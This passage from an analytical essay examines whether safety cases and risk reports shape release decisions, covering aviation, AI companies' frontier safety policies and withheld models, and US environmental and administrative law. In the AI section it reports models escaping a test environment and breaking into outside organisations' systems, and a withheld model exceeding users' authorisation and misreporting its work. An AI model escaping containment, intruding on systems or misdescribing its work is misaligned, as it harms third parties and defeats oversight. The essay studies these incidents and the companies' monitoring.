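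Others objected to how much Leveson's case rested on one accident. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, found that she gave much more space to the Nimrod than to writers with a different view. He also argued that one of her statements about offshore oil and gas was unsubstantiated and did not match published data from the North Sea. He accepted that she had usefully described the limits of safety cases, but he did not think she had shown that they don't work, and he noted that she had never said this was her aim.

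The Nimrod accident is ambiguous evidence against safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so, and says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave condemned the ministry's safety case regime as ineffective and wasteful, but he believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, write them itself and rename them "Risk Cases". Almost any form of assessment could fail if a company conceals open hazards and an adviser doesn't read the reports.

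Habli and colleagues say it is false that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, though they agree with critics that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Early researchers wanted the safety case to develop along with the system, and Britain's nuclear regulator describes a series of cases that starts with the early design, when a case can still influence the project. But Kelly, Hawkins and the same regulator all report that some safety cases come late. Nobody in this dispute gives a figure for how many come too late to affect the design.

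### Experiments on writers and reviewers

Experiments could settle some of this. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) wrote that researchers had shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. His own experiment tested whether notation influences the argument's structure, which is a narrower question than Leveson's. Two engineers might arrange the same argument differently because one drew a diagram and the other wrote prose, yet both might overlook the battery fault. So an effect on structure would not show that either notation makes people more biased.

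A more direct test would measure whether reviewers notice flaws. Researchers could take a realistic file on an insulin pump and plant ten flaws in it, such as a test at the wrong temperature or a hazard missing from the log. They would give one group of experienced reviewers the file as an argument that the pump is safe, and a second group the same evidence without a conclusion. If the first group found four flaws on average and the second found six, that would be good evidence for Leveson's view of how the format affects readers. Researchers could ask a third group to look for reasons the pump is unsafe, which would show whether the instructions matter more than the format.

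None of the sources in this dispute reports such an experiment. It would be much cheaper than most research on safety cases, because every reviewer could work from the same evidence and nobody would have to build a second system. It would not show how the format affects writers, who choose what goes into the file.

### Whether safety cases work

Even a biased safety case might do more good than harm if writing it leads engineers to find faults they would otherwise have missed. The evidence that Habli and colleagues found was poor. Its main source, a 2017 study by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature, which contained very little systematic research, and on interviews in which people described their own experience. Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases and turned out well, but Habli and colleagues regard these as detailed anecdotes, and nobody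 knows how the projects would have gone without a safety case.

Many practitioners like safety cases, which is some evidence in their favour, but engineers who have spent a year building one may value it for that reason alone. Habli and colleagues accept that, even in the worst case, producing safety cases gives engineers the impression that the cases are valuable. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) observes that little was known about how safety experts see the benefits and difficulties. It lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture, and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

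Accident statistics can't easily show whether safety cases prevent accidents. If North Sea accidents fell after 1992, when safety case regulations came in following the Piper Alpha disaster, the regulations might not be the reason. A disaster on that scale also leads companies to replace equipment, retrain crews and take more care, and they might have done so without the regulations. Comparing companies has a similar problem, because a company that writes thorough safety cases is probably careful in other ways too.

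A controlled trial would be better, but it would mean doing a project's safety work twice, by different methods. Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay for this. Companies that write safety cases also seldom publish them or share their data. The same difficulties affect research on most other safety activities, so the lack of good evidence does not count against safety cases in particular.

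Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with other ways of spending the money, and to study the steps by which each might prevent an accident. The main alternative is a detailed standard that tells engineers what to build. If a rule had required insulation along the whole length of a hot-air duct, an inspector could have checked the Nimrod against it, and the gaps would have clearly broken the rule. But people can only write rules about hazards they foresee. The danger on the Nimrod came from a combination of modifications made over 20 years, and safety cases are supposed to be good at finding such combinations.

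Whether a safety case is written backwards from its conclusion may depend partly on what people use it for. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and argued that healthcare might do best to use safety cases to set out risks, rather than to show a regulator that safety is acceptable. Hospital staff could then record that they don't know how often a pump fails, because they wouldn't have to defend a claim that it is safe enough. They would still have to decide whether to use the pump, and somebody might still want a particular answer.

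## Safety documents and release decisions at AI companies

AI companies have adopted the safety case, but mostly without an outside regulator that can refuse approval, as one can for a British nuclear plant or railway. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each set their own rules for what staff must show before a release, and their own executives judge whether staff have met them.

### What the companies require before a release

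OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI systems. Staff test a new model for these and write a Capabilities Report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers whether the model has reached the "High" threshold, which roughly means it would make a known route to severe harm much easier. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections around the model. The panel advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, who makes the decision. OpenAI may release a model at this level only if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

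Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the practice of older industries. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, staff design protections and write a safety case, and a governance body inside Google must judge the case adequate before the company releases the model widely. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

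At both companies, a document about a particular model can, on paper, stop its release, but the document is required only if the model is above a capability threshold. A model that staff place just below the threshold needs no Safeguards Report or safety case, so the earlier judgement about what the model can do may matter most.

Anthropic publishes its most thorough safety document, the risk report, on a regular schedule rather than with each release. But when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis of what has changed. If the model is only for internal use and Anthropic concludes that it poses significantly greater risks, the company has 30 days from that conclusion to publish the analysis, by which time staff may have been using the model for weeks.

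### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. Version 3, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

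The company promises to explain in each risk report whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, and to disclose any important departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report.

That last requirement led Anthropic to disclose in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block help with weapons. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that it revised its past assessment for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Earlier decisions to keep models available had thus relied on a protection that was partly missing. The August report came too late to inform those decisions, though it could inform the next ones, and a company interested only in defending its record would have had little reason to publish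 the finding.

The same report gave a worse rating for misalignment because Claude had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic's staff discovered this in July when they reviewed about 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed the runs only after a similar incident at OpenAI. He doubts the report's assurance that the company's monitoring would catch a model acting badly, because it missed the break-ins when they happened.

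By his account, the report's claims still lead to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is some evidence against post-hoc justification, since the writers could have kept the better rating and defended it. However, the company gave up little by doing so, because the policy doesn't require it to do more at "low" than at "very low".

The timetable limits how useful a risk report can be for any one release. When version 3 appeared, Mowshowitz complained that three to six months is a long interval for a company that releases a model about every two months. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong to the August report, notes that the report's cut-off date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. Readers had to look elsewhere for information specific to that model.

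Anthropic introduced the cut-off so that its experts would not have to incorporate last-minute changes, and because it holds these reports to a higher standard than system cards. A team with a month to check a settled set of facts will probably write a better report than one still receiving test results the night before a launch, but the better report describes models that people are already using.

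### Whether the policy still binds

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objects to the new policy: "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here." He argues that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety but also decides what counts as one, and that a company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it. He expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but he reads it as a plan the company can change, and he thinks outsiders have to trust the company.

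Two Anthropic executives still have to approve each risk report, and one of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is also responsible for approving the relevant deployment decisions, so Mowshowitz goes too far if he means that nobody has to approve anything. Anthropic also says it will delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It would stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The company makes all of these judgements itself, which is Mowshowitz's real complaint.

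GovAI observes that the goals in Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are not hard commitments either. Anthropic says missing one would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He takes significant responsibility for the change, which he had been pushing for about a year, and says some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause under certain conditions.

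The old rules were already becoming hard to apply. One required a special written case once a model could do certain kinds of AI research. In February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that this was getting difficult to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When a rule's trigger is subjective, the person judging it can choose how strictly the rule binds the company.

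Still, the old version had the advantage that outsiders could see whether a company that had promised to stop at a certain point stopped, rewrote the promise or broke it. Under the new version, the company only has to make an argument, even if some readers find it weak. Anthropic rewrote its promises several times and gave reasons each time.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
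| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | The short interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | The latest tests had been three days late |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main route to the harms in question | Eight days before the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4 |
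| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research is not met if overall progress is steady, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration | A week before the cut-off for the August risk report |

Each reason is defensible on its own. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in ordinary risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept at the planning stage and later compares its findings with those criteria. Revising a criterion when the result is nearly due resembles what the product director did with her scoring table in April. It doesn't prove the same motive, because people often discover that a definition is bad only when they try to use it.

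Mowshowitz has come to expect a leading company to move a threshold if a model technically crosses it but looks harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but stays below the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when doing so seems silly, because they are likely to rationalise when a release is close.

The policy has taken effect at least once. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports in the spring, but after reading the August one he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

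### Documents that came out after the model

Companies have sometimes published a safety document only after releasing the model to the public. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

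On this account, the tests came before the release but after the release date had been set, when a great many people were already working towards it. A terrible result that week would probably have stopped the launch, but a mildly worrying one that needed three more weeks of work to understand would have been much less likely to. Similarly, moderately bad news often failed to dislodge the favourite among Swider and Steed's applicants.

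The GPT-4o system card appeared on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. It rated GPT-4o as a "medium" risk, the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then permitted release. According to the card, outside testers had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June, so part of their testing preceded the launch and part followed it. Some of the later testing had an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI had not yet released the model's new voice features. Readers can compare the timing of the testing and the launch only because the card includes dates for some of the work, which many such documents omit.

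Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter, about three weeks later. Google had called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety.

The label "experimental" deserves some suspicion. If a company doesn't count an experimental release as the official launch, it can publish its safety document after the public has been using the model for weeks and still be on time by its own rules. For the people exposed to a risk, Google made the relevant decision when it gave them access to the model.

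Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 likewise came out after the model's system card. The public document was an edited version of an internal report, so outsiders can't tell from the publication date when the original was written. In all these cases, late publication is weak evidence that the assessment was late, but much better evidence that the company did not expect anyone outside to influence the release.

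### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off in which a model that never oversteps its instructions may also give up too easily when a task gets difficult, and said GPT-6.1 Astra had done better than earlier models on that kind of laziness.

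Test results most likely led to the decision. Jain compared the model with its predecessors on two kinds of behaviour, which would be hard to do without measuring them. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers voiced, which is consistent with this explanation because researchers tend to speak up when they see a bad result. Neither outlet mentions a finished safety report. If there was one, it may only have recorded what everyone in the meeting already knew.

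This case supports the view that safety documents inform release decisions. The company had a model ready but held it back after learning something about it, to its own disadvantage. One such case is stronger evidence than a long series of favourable reports, because it shows that at least one finding could change the decision.

The timing suggests other possible explanations for the decision. Over the summer, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A few days before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed further unexpected activity by its models on government websites. Executives of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another incident would have been unusually damaging at that moment, and caution brought better publicity than usual.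 OpenAI might have released the same model with the same scores a year earlier.

The tests could still matter even if public attention influenced the decision, because a company can set a stricter bar when the public is watching and then apply it honestly. But outsiders can't tell whether the company set the bar before the results came in. Jain's remarks to the press included no scores or pass mark, and "didn't quite" could mean a narrow miss on a fixed standard or a general feeling of unease.

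The stated faults were also commercial problems. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and then describes its work misleadingly, and a company with no interest in safety might hold such a model back for another month of training. Such overlap is common, and it makes a withheld model weaker evidence that a company puts safety first. A model that customers loved but the company refused to sell because it endangered other people would be stronger evidence.

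### Anthropic withholds Mythos, then releases a successor

Claude Mythos comes closer to that. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity only. An online summary of the system card, *Section 1*, describes the card as the first that Anthropic published for a model without a general commercial release.

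According to the same summary, Anthropic made the decision because of the model's hacking abilities, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The policy no longer treated hacking as one of its main threats. For the threats that the policy did cover, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel biological and chemical weapons to be low even if it released the model publicly, though with substantial uncertainty. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low", and in a separate risk report it described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released.

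The best-known decision by an AI company to withhold a model, Mythos, did not come from the framework the company had written for such decisions. The policy alone gave no reason to withhold the model. The people in charge did so because they saw a danger in its capabilities that the policy's formal categories left out. This reflects well on their judgement but less well on the documents, since a company that relied on them more strictly might have released the model.

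A defender of the policy could fairly reply that the tests of hacking ability were part of the safety work, whatever heading they came under, and that Anthropic published the results in a safety document. This work seems to have informed the decision, but the written risk ratings would have supported either choice.

A few months later, Anthropic released a new and more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. The underlying model was still dangerous, but the company had become better able, or at least more confident in its ability, to keep the public from using its dangerous capabilities.

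The public evidence fits two sequences of events. Engineers might have built the blocks, tested them until they met a standard, and only then asked for a launch date. Or the company might have decided it could not keep its best model off the market much longer and asked the engineers for the best blocks they could finish by June. In either case, the system card would describe tests carried out before deployment. It would help to see a launch plan from the spring and to know whether the date moved when a test failed.

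Before the public release, Anthropic also had to decide whether to let its own staff use Mythos. It made an early version available to them on 24 February 2026, the day version 3 of the policy took effect. It first held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before an internal deployment. The review was short, but unlike most of the documents in this section, it came before the exposure it was meant to assess.

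### Models that stay inside the company

By August Anthropic had a stronger internal model, which it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company does not plan to release the model but is not slowing its development work more broadly. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to figures Mowshowitz takes from the risk report.

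The company may have kept the model private because it was too specialised to sell, because it was too dangerous, or because releasing it might help competitors catch up. These reasons have very different implications for whether safety documents matter, but the decision would look the same in each case. Declining to sell the model also does little to reduce a threat such as sabotage inside the company, because staff are already using it.

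Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that at the end of November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and that Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved technical staff to security and alignment work and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help with research on their successors.

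Amodei called the postponement of training a proactive step and said that no particular safety or security risk had prompted it. If so, no test result or document changed the decision. He based it on a general view of where the technology was heading and explained it in an essay. He was justifying a decision to do less than the company's rules allowed, whereas critics of post-hoc justification tend to picture safety staff writing excuses for executives who rush ahead.

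A voluntary delay of this kind is reassuring only while the same person keeps making the same choice. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company is free to pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover, but the company is equally free to resume.

### Safety cases for finished models

All these decisions were about models that already existed. Feakins and colleagues criticised AI safety cases for starting at that point, and they trace the habit to the research that introduced safety cases to AI companies. An influential 2024 framework by Clymer and others focuses on deployment decisions and applies each safety case to a limited "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues say the resulting argument is that a system is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at the end of development. They don't think any other safety-critical industry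 would accept that argument.

Biological weapons illustrate the weakness. A company that begins its safety case with a finished model can test for dangerous answers and add a filter if it finds them, whereas one that begins before training can examine where the dangerous knowledge comes from. It might remove some material from the training data, then train the model to refuse certain requests, then teach it to reason about its safety rules before answering. Each step leaves some risk for the next to address, and a named person accepts whatever risk remains at the end. Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument along these lines.

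The comparison with aviation may understate how different AI development is. An engineer knows what each part of a jet engine is for, whereas nobody can predict with much confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. The Mythos case suggests this, since the jump in ability was what made news. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing at the end of development than aircraft makers do. That is a reason to do more before training where possible, but it also explains why researchers started with testing after training.

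Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has the more basic objection that writing a safety case puts a company's researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe" (quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*), which he expects to harm their thinking. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he proposes that companies instead publish risk reports, which would gather the evidence on how dangerous the situation is now and will soon be, without having to reach a favourable conclusion.

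Greenblatt also doubts that safety cases would work as their supporters hope, by forcing a company to stop when it can't make the case. He expects companies to write bad safety cases, and he doesn't expect a poor safety case to alarm anyone enough to cause strong action, though evidence that a model did something dangerous might. Staff who are busy arguing that a model is safe are less likely to look for that evidence, but he concedes that a company might suppress it whether or not its staff are writing safety cases.

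Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described the AI version of a safety case, not the original engineering version. Engineers call what worries him "paper safety", where the document merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is roughly what Greenblatt wants companies to do. They add that existing AI research does not aim at rubber-stamping, since its testing methods are quite rigorous.

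Starting early answers part of the objection, because it gives a company more chances to act on what it finds. But its engineers are still asked to argue that the system is safe, and one who has done so for three years may be harder to persuade otherwise than one who began last month. Greenblatt's point is the same one Leveson makes about safety cases in general. The Nimrod safety case gives the other side little support, since its writers had an established tradition to draw on and still produced a flawed document.

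It is also unclear whether calling the document a risk report makes its writers less inclined to argue for safety. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and in its policy it promises significant effort in investigating "the case for risk". Yet the August report's section on misalignment, which resembles a safety case in form, rests on Anthropic's claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions. In the libel experiment, students who only had to memorise the arguments also drifted towards one side, so writers may argue for safety even without being told to.

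Greenblatt and his critics disagree less than one would expect from the titles of their papers. He thinks companies should probably try to write a safety case, include it in the risk report and let people criticise it there. He also wants companies to say when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. This would test the documentation, because the attempt to write a safety case could fail in public.

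There is a little evidence that a team's argument for safety can change while it prepares the document. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is a talk by one of the people behind Anthropic's first report of this kind. The team had expected to use an argument it had written about before, but dropped it after finding that it was not currently workable. It found another argument that the risk was very low, and outside reviewers accepted that conclusion while disagreeing with some details. A team that merely wanted a document could have kept its original argument. Because the second argument did not fail, it is unknown whether the team would have given up the conclusion if it had.

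## How courts judge whether an assessment came too late

American judges have long had to decide whether officials used an assessment to make a decision or wrote it to defend one they had already made. Unlike most outsiders, judges can often see an agency's contracts, memos and emails. Environmental law requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before committing to it. Under a more general rule, no agency may defend a decision in court with reasons it did not give at the time.

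### What agencies must do first

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the effects and compares alternatives. If the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. It then either writes the full statement or issues a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the study.

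NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. An agency that learns a dam will wipe out a local fish population can still build the dam unless another law forbids it. Because officials are free to overrule an impact study, it can only help if they have it before they decide. The regulations under NEPA therefore barred agencies from using impact statements to "rationalize or justify decisions already made".

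### The Makah whale hunt

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000). The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, had a treaty right to hunt whales but had stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had almost exterminated the gray whale. The whales recovered, and in 1994 the government took them off the endangered list. The tribe then asked the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its fisheries service for help in getting a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission.

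| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Officials agree to work with the tribe, and NOAA writes an internal report on whether to support the request |
| January 1996 | A NOAA official emails colleagues that the agencies have agreed to support it |
| 22 March 1996 | NOAA signs a contract to propose a quota and help manage the hunt |
| June 1996 | American delegates propose the quota, then withdraw it for lack of votes |
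| June 1997 | A lawyer for two campaign groups complains that nobody has assessed the environmental effects |
| 22 August 1997 | The agencies issue a draft assessment, four weeks after promising one |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA signs a second contract with the tribe |
| 17 October 1997 | The agencies issue the final assessment and find no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The commission's annual meeting opens, and it approves a quota |

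The judges ruled two to one that the assessment came too late. They asked whether the agencies had already made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and decided that NOAA had done so when it signed the first contract and began to carry it out. They called this the "point of commitment", which is close to what this report calls a decision point. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment but didn't, so it might have had to break the contract if it had found serious harm. The delegates withdrew the proposal in 1996, but not to reconsider the environmental effects.

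The judges also found evidence in the 1997 assessment, where the agencies wrote that they still had to decide whether to support the tribe, although NOAA had promised its support in writing the year before. The agencies added that any sign of withdrawing support would probably lead to a difficult dispute with the tribe. The judges thought this strongly suggested that the agencies had leaned from the start towards finding no significant impact.

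The court never decided whether that finding was wrong. The majority thought it "highly likely" that the contract had biased the assessment, and ordered the agencies to suspend the contract and redo the assessment. The government would have to show that the new assessment was objective if it came back to court. The majority also stressed that an agency may prefer one option and begin planning before it writes an assessment.

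### The dissent

Judge Kleinfeld thought it obvious that officials had wanted the hunt before they assessed it, because otherwise they would not have done an assessment. He would have asked only whether they had stated the facts and alternatives fairly. The lower court had found nothing wrong with the text, and the majority had not identified an error either. He warned that if judges treat signs of a preference as evidence of bias, officials will stop writing their preferences down and will choose report writers they can rely on to agree with them.

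He also denied that the contract was irreversible. Nobody could hunt a whale until the commission had approved a quota and NOAA had issued regulations, and the second contract did not oblige NOAA to issue any. The commission had at first seemed unlikely to approve a quota, so an expensive 200-page study done earlier might have been wasted. He compared the majority's rule to booking the hall and paying the band before a couple gets engaged.

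Kleinfeld is persuasive on what the contract legally required, but less so on how free the agencies were in practice. He conceded that the tribe might reasonably have seen a change of policy as a betrayal. After two years of joint work, officials would have found it hard to change course even if no court could have stopped them.

He also had a different idea of what assessments are for. He thought they seldom change the minds of the people who started a project, but they give opponents facts to use, may persuade Congress to step in, and let the public check later whether the agency kept its promises. On this view, an assessment can be useful to others even if it comes too late to inform the agency's decision. The agency may also adjust the project. The Makah's second contract, which NOAA signed between the draft and final assessments, added a requirement that the hunt take place in the open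 ocean, apparently to protect whales that spend the whole year near the coast. The draft may have prompted that change, although the judges did not say where the idea came from.

### Why a preference is not enough

Ten years later, the Tenth Circuit, an appeals court for several western and central states, set out a strict test in *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010). The service planned to release captive-bred aplomado falcons, an endangered bird, in New Mexico and to remove some legal protection from those already living in the wild there. An environmental group argued that the service wanted to satisfy the Peregrine Fund, which bred the falcons, and so had settled on the plan before studying it.

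The emails looked damaging. One of the service's biologists called the plan "a done deal" and wrote that its purpose was to placate the Peregrine Fund. A biologist at the fund wrote that the service had "promised" the result. The service had also signed a grant agreement with the fund before finishing its assessment.

The service still won. The judges held that predetermination, the legal term for deciding the result of an assessment in advance, requires more than a preference. The agency must have committed itself "irreversibly and irretrievably" to a plan that depends on the assessment reaching a particular result. An email is evidence of this only if its contents can fairly be attributed to the agency, and a biologist could not bind the service. Under the grant agreement, the fund could receive more money if the plan went ahead, but would otherwise continue with work such as research and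 breeding. The service could therefore have dropped the plan without breaking the agreement. The judges said they would very likely have decided differently if the service had signed a binding contract like NOAA's.

They drew on earlier cases in which courts had made the same distinction.

| What had happened before the assessment was complete | Did it count as a commitment? |
|---|---|
| A highway agency's contractor had agreed to deliver a finding of no significant impact by a fixed date | Yes |
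| An agency had issued 14 permits to kill mute swans | Probably, at a preliminary stage of the case |
| A senior official had told a press conference that the government would ban snowmobiles from Yellowstone National Park | Yes |
| The US Air Force had made agreements with Germany that would take effect only after the assessment | No |
| Forest Service staff had written a memo that considered waiving a limit on roads | No |

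The highway contractor's agreement is about as clear as evidence of predetermination gets, because it specified the report's conclusion in advance. Few organisations put this in writing. Under the Tenth Circuit's test, officials can have an unstated preference for one option as long as they have not bound the agency to it, even if they would never have chosen another. A finding of predetermination is therefore strong evidence that the decision came before the assessment, but a failed claim does little to show that the assessment informed the decision.

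The meaning of "resources" is also open to dispute. The Tenth Circuit noted that later Ninth Circuit decisions had looked mainly for commitments of natural resources, not necessarily of money. An agency in the western states might therefore spend heavily on a project without counting as committed, even though the spending would make the project harder to abandon.

### Whether judges should read the emails

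Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had refused in 2005 to search the Navy's internal emails for proof that the Navy had made up its mind. The court thought judges should generally look only at whether the impact statement was adequate. It reasoned that an agency consists of many people with different aims, who may stop discussing their doubts in writing if a court can use what they write. It also expected that if an agency was merely rationalising a decision, its failure to investigate the effects thoroughly would reveal this.

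The Tenth Circuit doubted that bias would always be visible in the text, and the experiments on distortion support that doubt. In the earlier example, even a colleague would have had trouble spotting the analyst's small misreadings, and a judge reading only her final document would have had less information.

The Tenth Circuit answered the concern about discouraging frank discussion by saying that its strict test makes unguarded remarks harmless, because an email seldom commits an agency to anything. That should reassure officials, but it also means the emails will rarely help anyone who challenges the agency. Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, agreed with the result but thought the court had not needed to decide whether judges may look beyond the assessment, since the environmental group would have lost either way.

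### More deference to agencies

These challenges have probably become harder to win since the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court cancelled the approval because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail.

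It added that a flawed statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval, at least if there is no reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller study. On the informing account, too, the test is whether a different finding could have changed the decision. But in court, the answer can favour the agency. If officials were so determined that no finding would have changed their minds, a court could conclude that the flaw made no difference and let the approval stand.

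It is unclear whether judges will reason this way when an agency has committed too early, because the railway case concerned a study's scope, not its timing. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Supreme Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error. The White House had also rescinded its NEPA regulations shortly before the railway ruling, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). Judges in the whale and falcon cases had relied partly on those regulations.

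The Supreme Court complained that intrusive review had led agencies to write ever longer impact statements to protect themselves in court. Feldman and March give much the same explanation for why managers order more analysis than they can use. In 2023 Congress had already limited most statements to 150 pages and two years of work.

### Reasons that arrive after the decision

The rule against defending a decision with later reasons goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. The commission relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on its experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to consider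 it, because an agency's action must be judged on the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

The new argument may have been sound. But Congress had given the decision to the commission, and nobody could know whether the commissioners would have issued the order for that reason.

The Supreme Court applied the rule to a cabinet department in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). Since 2012 the department had let people who had come to the country as children without authorisation apply for two years' protection from deportation, and about 700,000 had done so. In September 2017 its acting head, Elaine Duke, ended the programme on the ground that it was illegal. A judge found her explanation inadequate, and in June 2018 her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo giving further reasons.

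Nielsen could have explained Duke's reasons more fully or made a new decision for her own reasons. According to the Court, she did neither, because she left Duke's decision in place and defended it on largely new grounds. The Court therefore ignored those grounds. It found Duke's own memo insufficient, partly because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it.

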